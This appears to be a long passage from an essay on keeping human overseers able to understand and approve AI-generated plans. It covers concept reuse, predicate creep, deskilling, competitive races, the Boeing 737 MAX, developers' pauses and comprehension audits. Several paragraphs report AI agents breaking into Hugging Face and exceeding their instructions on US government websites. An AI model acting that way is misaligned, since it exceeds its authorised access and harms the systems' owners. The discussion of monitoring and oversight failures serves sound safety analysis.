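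The teaching load still grows with a low β if the flow of plans keeps doubling. With β = 0.5 and a total that doubles every four months, the hours of teaching double every eight months. If a panel spends 40% of its hours on teaching now, teaching alone would take up all of them in about eleven months, compared with just over five if teaching hours doubled every four months. But the hours spent on refreshing and deciding still double every four months, so the panel would run out of time sooner.

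### Measuring the rate in one field

An organisation can estimate its own β from old plans. It would take 200 of them in date order and ask two people who know the field to list, separately, the concepts that each plan depends on. After they settle their differences, they count how many distinct concepts had appeared after 100 plans and after 200. Then

β = log₂(total after 200 / total after 100)

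If the total rises from 30 to 42, β is about 0.5. If it rises from 30 to 56, β is about 0.9.

The result depends heavily on what counts as the same concept. Someone who classes collateral sensitivity as "drug resistance" will find a lot of reuse that no overseer would experience. Under a stricter rule, two plans share a concept only if a person who passed the test for one could predict what the other will do without further teaching. The organisation can test this on a few overseers.

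The organisation also shouldn't assume that β will stay the same. *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law* (2025) finds that the exponent changes with length even for ordinary texts. With AI plans, β could jump when a new model produces ideas that the old one never did, so the organisation should repeat the count whenever it changes models.

In software, the answer depends on how many projects an overseer covers. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined how AI coding agents used libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, in 26,760 changes they proposed to 1,832 projects. Only 1.3% of the changes added a library to the list that a project relies on, but the agents used 3,988 different external libraries across all the projects. An overseer of one project would therefore rarely have to learn about a new library, while an overseer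 of all 1,832 would have to keep learning. Narrower jobs should lower β, so an organisation should measure it on the plans that one overseer sees.

The additions were also concentrated in 345 changes, which added 2,128 libraries, about six each. Much of the variety came from a few changes that set up whole new projects. But counting libraries probably understates how many new concepts agents introduce, because an agent can use an old library in a way nobody has seen before. Twist and Zhang suspect that agents avoid new libraries partly because they have trouble installing them.

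We can easily overestimate how often people will reuse something that looks reusable. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) studied LEGO-Prover, an AI system that saves small mathematical results, or lemmas, for use in later proofs. In their largest test, the system found 189 proofs and had 583 saved lemmas to draw on, but no lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof. They found no sign of reuse with looser comparisons either, apparently because the lemmas were too specific to the problems they came from.

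*SkillCraft* (2026) reports the opposite for AI agents that save short routines. The agents reused their routines between 2.3 and 4.9 times on average, but the designers built the tasks to need the same steps repeatedly. Both results are about machines, but a lesson for people can be too specific in the same way. If the director studies only the two drugs in the first plan, she may have to start again when a plan involves a third. Adding a few cases with other drugs would lengthen the first lesson but probably shorten several later ones.

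### Keeping a record of taught concepts

To reuse a lesson, an organisation has to know who has learned what. An entry for the hospital might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The concept | Collateral sensitivity: resistance to one antibiotic can make a bacterium easier to kill with another |
| Where it holds | These two drugs, in strains from adult intensive care |
| Where it fails | Mutations that cause resistance to both drugs |
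| What to learn first | Mutation and resistance |
| Who has passed | Medical director, 10 out of 12, without AI help, 4 March |
| When the pass lapses | After 12 months, or after 6 months without use |
| Plans that relied on it | Two, with their results |

The entries about where the concept holds and fails are most useful when a new plan arrives, because the overseer can use them to check whether the old lesson applies. If the concept turns out to be wrong, the hospital can use the list of plans to find every approval that depended on it, instead of relying on people to remember.

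The lapse date will be a guess at first. To improve it, the organisation can retest a few overseers on new cases after three, six and twelve months, and set the date before most of them would fail. Frequent lapses add only a modest amount of time. If a pass lapses after five plans and relearning takes six hours, a concept used in ten plans takes 3.3 hours per plan instead of 2.7.

An organisation can also use the record to decide what to teach before any plan needs it. In the example of a company deciding whether to delay a plan, the lesson cost $20,000 and the delay cost $300,000. If teaching early would avoid the whole delay, it saves money on average whenever the chance that a plan will need the concept is above 1 in 16. Good candidates are concepts that keep coming up in the AI system's unfinished work and concepts closely related to one that has just arrived, since new concepts tend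 to cluster. The overseers' time usually limits how much they can be taught early, and they may forget a concept taught a year too early before it becomes useful.

### Giving new concepts names

A concept needs a name before anyone can look it up, and naming it is harder when it came from an AI. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for the concepts that AI systems use. A good word is general enough to be useful in many situations and precise enough to be informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to everything but conveys very little. Entries in a record of concepts should be similarly general and precise.

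They also argue that people are less likely to assume they already understand an idea if it has a new name. A doctor who has rotated drugs for years might assume they know what a "rotation schedule" is, but would realize from an unfamiliar name that there is something to learn.

In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to a small language model. They left the model unchanged and trained only the numbers that represent each new word, using examples of answers with some property, such as being one sentence long, flattering or wrong. Across seven properties, using the new word in a request produced on average 92% of the change that the examples showed.

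They then asked the model to describe each word, and used its description in place of the word. The descriptions produced 83% of the change on average, but the results varied. One word made the model say "like" as often as in the examples, while the model's description of that word had only 32% of the effect. So a model can use a concept well and still describe it badly, and an overseer who learns from the description would miss most of the concept.

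Familiar words can mislead people too. When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms of the word that meant a one-sentence answer, one of the model's answers was "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the responses of a much larger model. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people wouldn't guess this meaning.

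An organisation can use their check by asking the AI system for one plan using the concept's name and another using the written description from the record, then comparing the two. If the plans differ in ways that matter, the description leaves out part of what the name means to the system. These experiments didn't teach any of the new words to people, so it is unclear how much time a shared vocabulary would save overseers.

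### When a familiar concept no longer fits

Approving a new plan because it resembles an old one is quick, but the US rules for medical devices show how it can go wrong. Under the 510(k) process, a company can sell many kinds of device after showing the FDA that each is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the *predicate*. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way. Pai (2021) points out in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* that a chain of such comparisons soon makes the original justification hard to work out. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found that a typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 earlier devices in its ancestry, spread over about seven generations.

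One such chain led to the DePuy ASR XL, a hip implant with metal surfaces that rub against each other. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. By 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales was reporting that about 13% of these implants needed further surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

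According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, the implant combined three features that the company had compared with different predicates. Each feature had a precedent, but no clinical study had tested the combination. Lefkovich and Rothenberg call the gradual version of this problem *predicate creep*. Each device differs only slightly from the one before, but after enough steps the newest may have little in common with the one originally tested.

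An overseer can drift in the same way. Suppose the director approves alternating two antibiotics in adult intensive care. The next plan replaces one drug with a closely related one, the plan after that extends the schedule to the children's ward, and a third switches drugs less often. Each plan looks much like the one before, but if each keeps 95% of what the previous plan shared with the cases she studied, only about 70% remains after seven changes. By then she may be relying on a concept that no longer applies.

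Approving a device because it resembles an earlier one is often good enough. Of 2,118 hip devices approved between 1976 and 2020, companies recalled 34 (1.6%) for problems with the implant's design, according to *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval*. Recalls miss some bad devices, but a rate that low doesn't suggest that most comparisons were unsound. The larger concern is how far a mistake can spread to later devices. Of 51 hip devices approved in the year to May 2020, 32 had an ancestor recalled for its design. The newer devices may not share the fault, but someone ought to check. The rules don't require this, because even a recalled device can usually serve as a predicate if its maker withdrew it voluntarily, as UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains.

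Lefkovich and Rothenberg propose using FDA product codes as a simple warning sign. The FDA gives each device a code based on its technology and intended use, so a new code somewhere in the chain suggests that something important has changed. They found 50 devices with 15 different codes in the chain behind one surgical robot. An organisation could similarly flag any plan whose drugs, patients or scale fall outside the "where it holds" entry in its record, and any plan that combines concepts nobody has used together before. It should be especially wary if the main argument for a plan is that overseers approved a similar one.

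When a plan is flagged, the overseer should compare it with the cases she originally studied rather than with the last plan she approved. She should then predict the result of at least one new case from the new setting. If she gets it wrong, the organisation should treat the concept as new and teach it again. This check might take an hour or two per flagged plan, much less than a 12-hour lesson.

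### When overseers forget

Overseers may also lose a concept they once understood well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI systems erodes the skills needed for oversight. The more work a system does, the less practice its overseers get, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they have to step in.

The evidence for this is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in one study, doctors began using an AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. Afterwards, the share of examinations in which they found a precancerous growth without the system's help fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study only compared the periods before and after, so something else may have caused the fall.

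A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar system. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% afterwards. But there were only six experienced doctors, so the margin of error is wide enough that the rate could still have fallen to about 23%. These doctors kept doing the examinations themselves while the system pointed things out. An overseer who only approves plans gets less practice, so she may forget more.

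There is better evidence that people learn less in the first place if AI does the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers two short tasks using a programming library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), though the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer needs most.

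Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four developers who had it write all their code averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts and solved their own errors averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the keener learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, the results suggest that a refresher could use an AI tutor to explain the concept and then have the overseer work through the cases herself.

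The trial runs showed how hard it is to keep AI out of a test. On Shen and Tamkin's first platform, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin switched platforms and checked screen recordings. An organisation that lets overseers take the test unsupervised at their desks shouldn't put much trust in the passes it records.

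Mitchell and colleagues list several signs that an overseer's judgment is fading. Her reviews get faster while her approval rate stays the same, she overrules the system less often, or she stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Reuse makes some of these signs hard to read. A review that took 13 hours the first time ought to take much less the tenth time, and she might overrule the system less because it has improved. A more direct check is to plant known flaws in some plans and see whether she catches them. (Someone has to make sure that no planted flaw is ever carried out.)

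An overseer who normally catches 70% of planted flaws would miss three in a row less than 3% of the time, so three misses are a good reason to retrain her. But if her catch rate had fallen to 35%, she would miss the next three only 27% of the time, so an organisation that plants one flaw every few months could take years to notice the decline. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that managers may use such records to judge overseers' performance, which would encourage them to look for the planted flaws and neglect the rest of the plan.

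The main remedy is practice without the system. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares this to pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot, and argues that institutions should require the practice instead of relying on each person's good intentions. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular retraining, and rotating people between tasks done with AI and tasks done alone. The medical director could spend an hour a month predicting how resistance will develop in a few real cases before she sees the system's forecast. If she decides on 40 plans a year, this adds 0.3 hours to each, raising the time needed for a concept that serves ten plans from 2.7 to 3 hours per plan.

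## Why teaching gets skipped when rivals are moving faster

An organisation may skip teaching even when it has time for it, because a rival that skips the lessons may win the market. Suppose two software firms compete for a contract worth 100. If both teach their overseers before asking them to approve plans, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50. If both skip the teaching, the odds are still even. A firm that skips alone saves enough time to win 80% of the time, but skipping also lets some bad plans through. Let x be the loss a firm expects to bear itself from those plans.

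| | Rival teaches | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm teaches | 50 | 20 |
| Firm skips | 80 − x | 50 − x |

The firm gains 30 and loses x by skipping, whatever the rival does, so skipping is the better choice whenever x is below 30. If x is 10, both firms skip and each expects 40, rather than the 50 each would expect if both taught. They expect less because neither gets ahead of the other and both end up with the bad plans. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

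Only the harm that falls on the firm counts towards x. Suppose skipping causes an expected harm of 60, and customers bear 50 of it. The firm's x is then 10, so it skips. If both firms do this, they cause 120 of expected harm while competing for a prize of 100 that one of them would have won anyway. If a court made each firm pay for more than half the harm it caused, x would rise above 30 and both would teach.

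A large lead also makes skipping less attractive. Suppose one firm is so far ahead that it wins 95% of the time when both firms teach or both skip. It is certain to win if it skips alone, and its chance falls to 80% if only its rival skips. Neither firm can gain more than 15 percentage points by skipping, so both teach when x is 20, whereas two evenly matched firms would both skip. When x is 10, there is no stable outcome, because the leader wants to skip only if its rival does, and the rival wants to skip only if the leader doesn't.

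Teaching may also improve the product, since an overseer who understands a plan can suggest a better one. If those improvements are worth 12 to the firm, the firm gains by skipping teaching only when x is below 18. Nobody has measured this benefit for AI plans, so a firm in a hurry can easily assume it is zero.

Firms that compete repeatedly have another reason to teach. Suppose that after each contract there is a probability δ of another one, and that each firm teaches until it sees the other skip, then skips from then on. Teaching pays if

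δ ≥ 1 − x/30

If x is 10, the chance of another contract must be at least two in three. Each firm must also be able to tell whether the other taught its overseers. This is harder to see than a product release, because hardly anyone outside a company knows whether its overseers spent an afternoon learning or clicked through some slides.

### A model of a race between several teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams choose how much safety to give up, not only whether to skip one step. The n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

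A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can make up for a lack of skill by taking risks when µ is low, but when µ is high, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s·e, because the team gets 1 rather than 1 − e if the project succeeds. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and its chance of disaster in those cases is now higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

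s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses total safety. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with µ = 1, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from least capable to most capable.

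| Chance of a disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk, and adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

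Information about the teams' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. The risk is lowest when the teams have no such information. When everyone knows every team's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its capability lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.1 and the chance of a disaster is 90%. AI developers are probably close to this case, since public benchmarks let them compare their models within days of a release, and the best coding agents are nearly tied.

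Teams in this model cut corners even though a disaster leaves every team with nothing. So making a firm bear the full harm of its own mistakes isn't enough to stop it cutting corners if it regards losing the race as almost as bad. In the two-firm example, a firm that expects to go bankrupt unless it wins has little reason to care about a later lawsuit.

As AI speeds up the rest of the work, teaching takes up a larger share of the schedule and becomes more tempting to skip. In the model, this corresponds to a lower µ, which leads teams to take fewer precautions.

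We shouldn't take the percentages as forecasts. The model has a single winner, no customers who might prefer a careful supplier, and no courts or regulators. Its teams also can't make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could.

### Reasons a race might be less dangerous

*To regulate or not* (2019) presents a later model in which safe developers spend more and move more slowly, while unsafe ones move faster but bear the risk of their own setbacks. The outcome depends heavily on how many rounds the race lasts. In a short race, the developers who ignore safety tend to win, which leaves society worse off. But each developer's interests conflict with society's only under some conditions, so a rule imposed on every race could do harm in some of them. A company deciding whether to teach its overseers therefore shouldn't assume it is in a prisoner's dilemma without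 checking whether those conditions hold.

Waiting can even be the more profitable choice. One variant of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) values a firm's position after release at

π/(r + λ)

where π is its yearly profit, r is the discount rate and λ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends the profits. Suppose a firm that releases now would make $100 million a year, with r and λ both at 5%. Its position is worth $1 billion. If it waits three months to teach its overseers and fix what they find, λ falls to 3%, but a rival takes some customers and profits fall to $90 million. The position is then worth $1.125 billion, or about $1.11 billion after discounting for the wait. The firm should wait unless it would lose more than about 19% of its profits by doing so.

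However, a firm gains much less from its own caution if rivals can also cause the catastrophe. Suppose rivals' systems account for four of the five percentage points of risk. If waiting reduces the firm's own point by the same proportion as before, to 0.6, the total falls only to 4.6%. The position is then worth about $940 million, so waiting loses money.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the claim that racing is in a racer's own interest. It argues that people underestimate the dangers of racing and may overestimate what the winner gets, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The last point matters a lot in the two-firm example, because a firm that skips teaching expects 80 − x only if its rival keeps teaching. If the rival would notice and skip it too, the firm expects 50 − x, which is worse than the 50 it had. But this gives a firm a reason to keep teaching only if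 its rival is teaching now and would notice the change.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people actually behave in a simulated race. Pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk to the player that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The results suggest that comfort with risk only partly explains why people chose unsafe development. Their initial choices, their opponents' behaviour and a fear of falling behind also seemed to influence them.

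Players in an experiment have much less at stake than a company does. But if managers react the same way, a firm might skip teaching even when x is above 30, because a rival has just released something impressive. Showing managers a better estimate of x might not change their minds. It would probably help more to decide ahead of the rival's release, while nobody feels behind, which plans get teaching.

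### The Boeing 737 MAX, where teaching was the cost to avoid

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, which had long bought its new planes from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane, but decided instead to put larger engines on the 737, a model first certified in 1967, and called the result the 737 MAX.

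Airlines already employed thousands of 737 pilots, and the 737 MAX would be cheaper to adopt if those pilots could switch to it after a short computer course, without time in a flight simulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this "Level B" training, and it was a design objective for the MAX, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2011, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required simulator training.

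The larger engines tended to push the plane's nose up in some situations. To counteract this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on just one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down even when it wasn't too high.

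Pilots and the officials approving the plane needed to understand MCAS to predict what the plane would do, but explaining it put Boeing's target for limiting pilot training at risk. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification and training work, and proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know that Boeing had recently given MCAS much more power to move the plane's nose. In 2017, when the Indonesian airline Lion Air was considering simulator training for its pilots, Boeing persuaded it that they didn't need any.

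On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots could not regain control, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 triggered MCAS four times. The pilots again could not regain control, and 157 people died.

The Lion Air plane had the same problem the day before it crashed. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned what had saved the plane.

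That flight shows how valuable the right idea can be, but it doesn't prove that simulator training would have prevented the crashes. A short session might not have covered this failure. The software also relied on a single sensor, which was bad design however well the pilots were trained. The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blame several things besides competition. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment among the problems they found.

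The people who approved the MAX's design are a better comparison for teach-then-approve. According to the House committee's report, the chief project engineer of the MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it. He later said he hadn't known it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He also hadn't known about a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond in four seconds. An hour of learning how MCAS could fail would have given him reasons to ask about the sensor, repeated activation and the simulator test.

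Avoiding the training did far more harm than good. The crashes killed 346 people, led to the grounding of Boeing's best-selling jet and cost billions of dollars, according to Levin (2020) in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. In January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion and reversed its position, recommending simulator training for all MAX pilots.

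The decision may still have looked reasonable to people inside the company. Suppose they expected a simulator requirement to cost $1 billion in discounts and lost orders. If a disaster costs $18 billion, avoiding the requirement saves money on average as long as it raises the chance of a disaster by less than about 5.6 percentage points. A manager who thought it added one point would have expected to save $820 million. The people estimating the risk got it wrong, and they lacked the facts that would have corrected them. A firm that skips teaching also loses information about how dangerous skipping it is.

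### What AI developers have done

Most of the public evidence about AI developers concerns OpenAI. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had given staff and outside testers only days to test its newest models for dangers, compared with months for GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may well be true, but automated tests cover only the dangers that someone has thought of.

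In the same month, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles the most serious risks from its models. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the new version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

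A clause like this might discourage rivals from cutting corners, because they would gain less from it. In the two-firm example, a firm that skips can't expect 80 − x if the other has promised to do the same. But if several rivals have similar clauses, the least careful one could loosen everybody's requirements by releasing something without safeguards. If each of five rivals has a 10% chance of doing so, there is a 41% chance that at least one will.

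In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on its legal obligations and said that the Preparedness Framework ["remains the foundation"](#) for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI was rewriting the document by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and was still working on a framework for its new practices in late September. Its August announcement doesn't mention the clause about rivals.

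OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence against this. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored.

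In September, OpenAI halted training for the second time in three months, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour. The decision came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing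 frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

These decisions are good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept weeks of delay while its rivals keep working. They fit the two-firm example fairly well, since each pause followed an incident that had embarrassed the company and raised the likely damage from another, so x had become large and easy to see. The loss from an overseer who doesn't understand a plan is much harder to see before something goes wrong.

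OpenAI may also have expected its rivals to slow down. By August, the leading AI companies had signed a joint letter about pacing development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, though Axios notes that neither was stopping. Jackson doubts this restraint would last, because Anthropic might take advantage of a delay, and Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have strong incentives to catch up. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

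OpenAI used these delays to isolate its systems from the internet, extend its monitoring and test how its models behaved, not for teaching. Nobody had to learn a new concept and pass a test before training could resume. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, but they don't have to show that they understand the reasons.

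One of the new rules resembles teach-then-approve. When monitoring detects what is probably a serious security violation, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This stops work when people don't understand what is happening, just as a teaching rule holds up a plan they don't understand. But a false alarm delays one piece of work for a while, whereas a plan with unfamiliar concepts may have to wait for days.

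OpenAI has also proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk. Writing one could teach the people who write it a great deal. But the person who approves it might read only the summary, in which case the documents would add to the delay without helping her understand the risks.

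### Signs that the teaching step is becoming a formality

A company under pressure can effectively stop teaching its overseers while keeping the lessons, tests and signatures. It only has to make each of them easier, and its rivals and customers would see no change. Boeing, for example, gave 737 MAX pilots a training course that left out the concept they most needed.

An early sign that teaching will be skipped is that someone decides how long the lesson will be before anyone has listed the concepts. Boeing set its training target first and then had to make its description of the plane fit. An AI company might similarly promise its product teams that no lesson will take more than half an hour. That limit is fine for most plans, but it applies to the hardest concepts as well as the easiest.

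The easiest way to skip teaching is to class a plan as having no new concepts, so that no lesson is scheduled. If a company classes 80% of its plans this way one year and 95% the next, the share it teaches falls from 20% to 5%, even though no lesson has become shorter. The increase in familiar plans could be genuine, because overseers learn concepts that they can reuse. To check, someone with no stake in the plans could sample 30 of those classed as familiar and ask overseers to predict what each will do. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled plan.

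The wording of plans can show the same thing. It's a bad sign if people discuss how much teaching a description will trigger, as Boeing's employees did in 2013, or if plans increasingly describe new methods as extensions of old ones.

A perfect test record should also worry people. On the twelve-question test described earlier, an overseer who judges nine plans in ten correctly passes 89% of the time. At that rate, thirty first attempts in a row would all be passes only about 3% of the time. If overseers judge 95% of plans correctly, the chance rises to 55%, so a perfect record might just mean that they are very good. Testing them on new, harder cases would help show whether they are good or the test is too easy.

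Rejections are a poor guide to whether the teaching works. If 2% of plans are bad and taught overseers catch 70% of those, they should reject about 1.4 bad plans in every hundred, so there is about a 50% chance that they reject no bad plans in a set of 50. The questions that overseers ask are more informative. If overseers almost never ask which strains the laboratory has tested after a lesson on collateral sensitivity, the lesson probably isn't teaching them to use the idea.

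Dates and times are harder to fake than understanding, and they take almost no effort to record. If lessons usually take two hours but average 40 minutes in the week before a release, the company is cutting them short to meet the deadline. If some overseers take the test after signing the approval, the company is no longer using the test to decide anything. The company should also count exceptions and note whether they become more common after a rival releases a product.

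The simplest check is to wait a week after someone approves a plan, then ask them without warning how it could fail. For MCAS, it would have been enough to ask how many sensors it relied on, whether it could activate again after the pilots corrected it, and how long a pilot had taken to respond in the simulator.

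## Making the requirement hold under competition

Surprise questions a week after an approval are useful only if somebody keeps asking them and bad answers have consequences. A company that has fallen behind its rivals will be tempted to drop both the questions and the consequences. It is less likely to do so if someone who gains nothing from the company moving faster can check on it or penalise it.

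| What keeps the teaching in place | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own rule | Overseers' hours | The company can drop it |
| Audits of what people understand | About 50 hours per audit | A sample can miss the worst plan |
| A law on overseers' understanding | Inspections and records | People can comply on paper |
| Government approval before release | Delay to every release | Officials may be too few, or may not understand either |
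| Liability for harm | Damages and insurance | It acts after the harm |
| An agreement between developers | Delay, and a risk of lawsuits | Rivals can cheat or refuse to join |

A company's own rule is the easiest of these to adopt and the easiest to abandon. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train any AI system until it could be sure its safeguards were good enough. According to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), the company's chief science officer thought that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". An afternoon's lesson delays a company far less than halting a training run, so a teaching rule might last longer than that promise did. But anyone whose release is waiting for the lesson will think of the same argument.

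### What a comprehension audit examines

The most detailed proposal for an outside check is the *comprehension audit*, in which independent auditors orally examine the people responsible for a piece of work to see whether they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues designed it for frontier AI companies. They found no published scheme that makes further development depend on evidence of human understanding.

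Each audit covers one "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution might involve hundreds of code changes or hundreds of AI agents working at once. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

The people responsible need a deep understanding of the design, the software's behavior, and the reasons for their choices. They need only good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. They don't have to explain what happens inside a model or why it behaves as it does, beyond what the industry already knows.

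Nobody could pass without that last exemption, but it also means the audits protect only knowledge that people could reasonably have. If a plan depends on an idea no human has worked out yet, like the transistor attack that Christiano and colleagues imagined, a team could pass without knowing that idea.

The auditors prepare in secret. They read the code, experimental results and decision records, and they can use AI to help them learn, as long as they understand the work well enough to question people about it themselves. They tell the team only after preparing, and the meeting follows soon enough that nobody has time to cram. Bodkin and colleagues don't fix the number of days. If the meeting doesn't happen by the deadline, the work goes on hold until it does.

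The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes. Team members can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They have to say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors are judging what the team understood at the time. The auditors also ask questions that aren't on the agenda, which makes rehearsed answers less useful.

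A team passes if every important aspect has at least one person who can answer questions about it adequately. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for fixing the gap, if the gap is in something less critical or arose because an expert recently left. It fails if it has one critical gap or widespread ignorance about something important. A team can still pass if it makes a scientific misjudgement, because that doesn't count as a failure of understanding.

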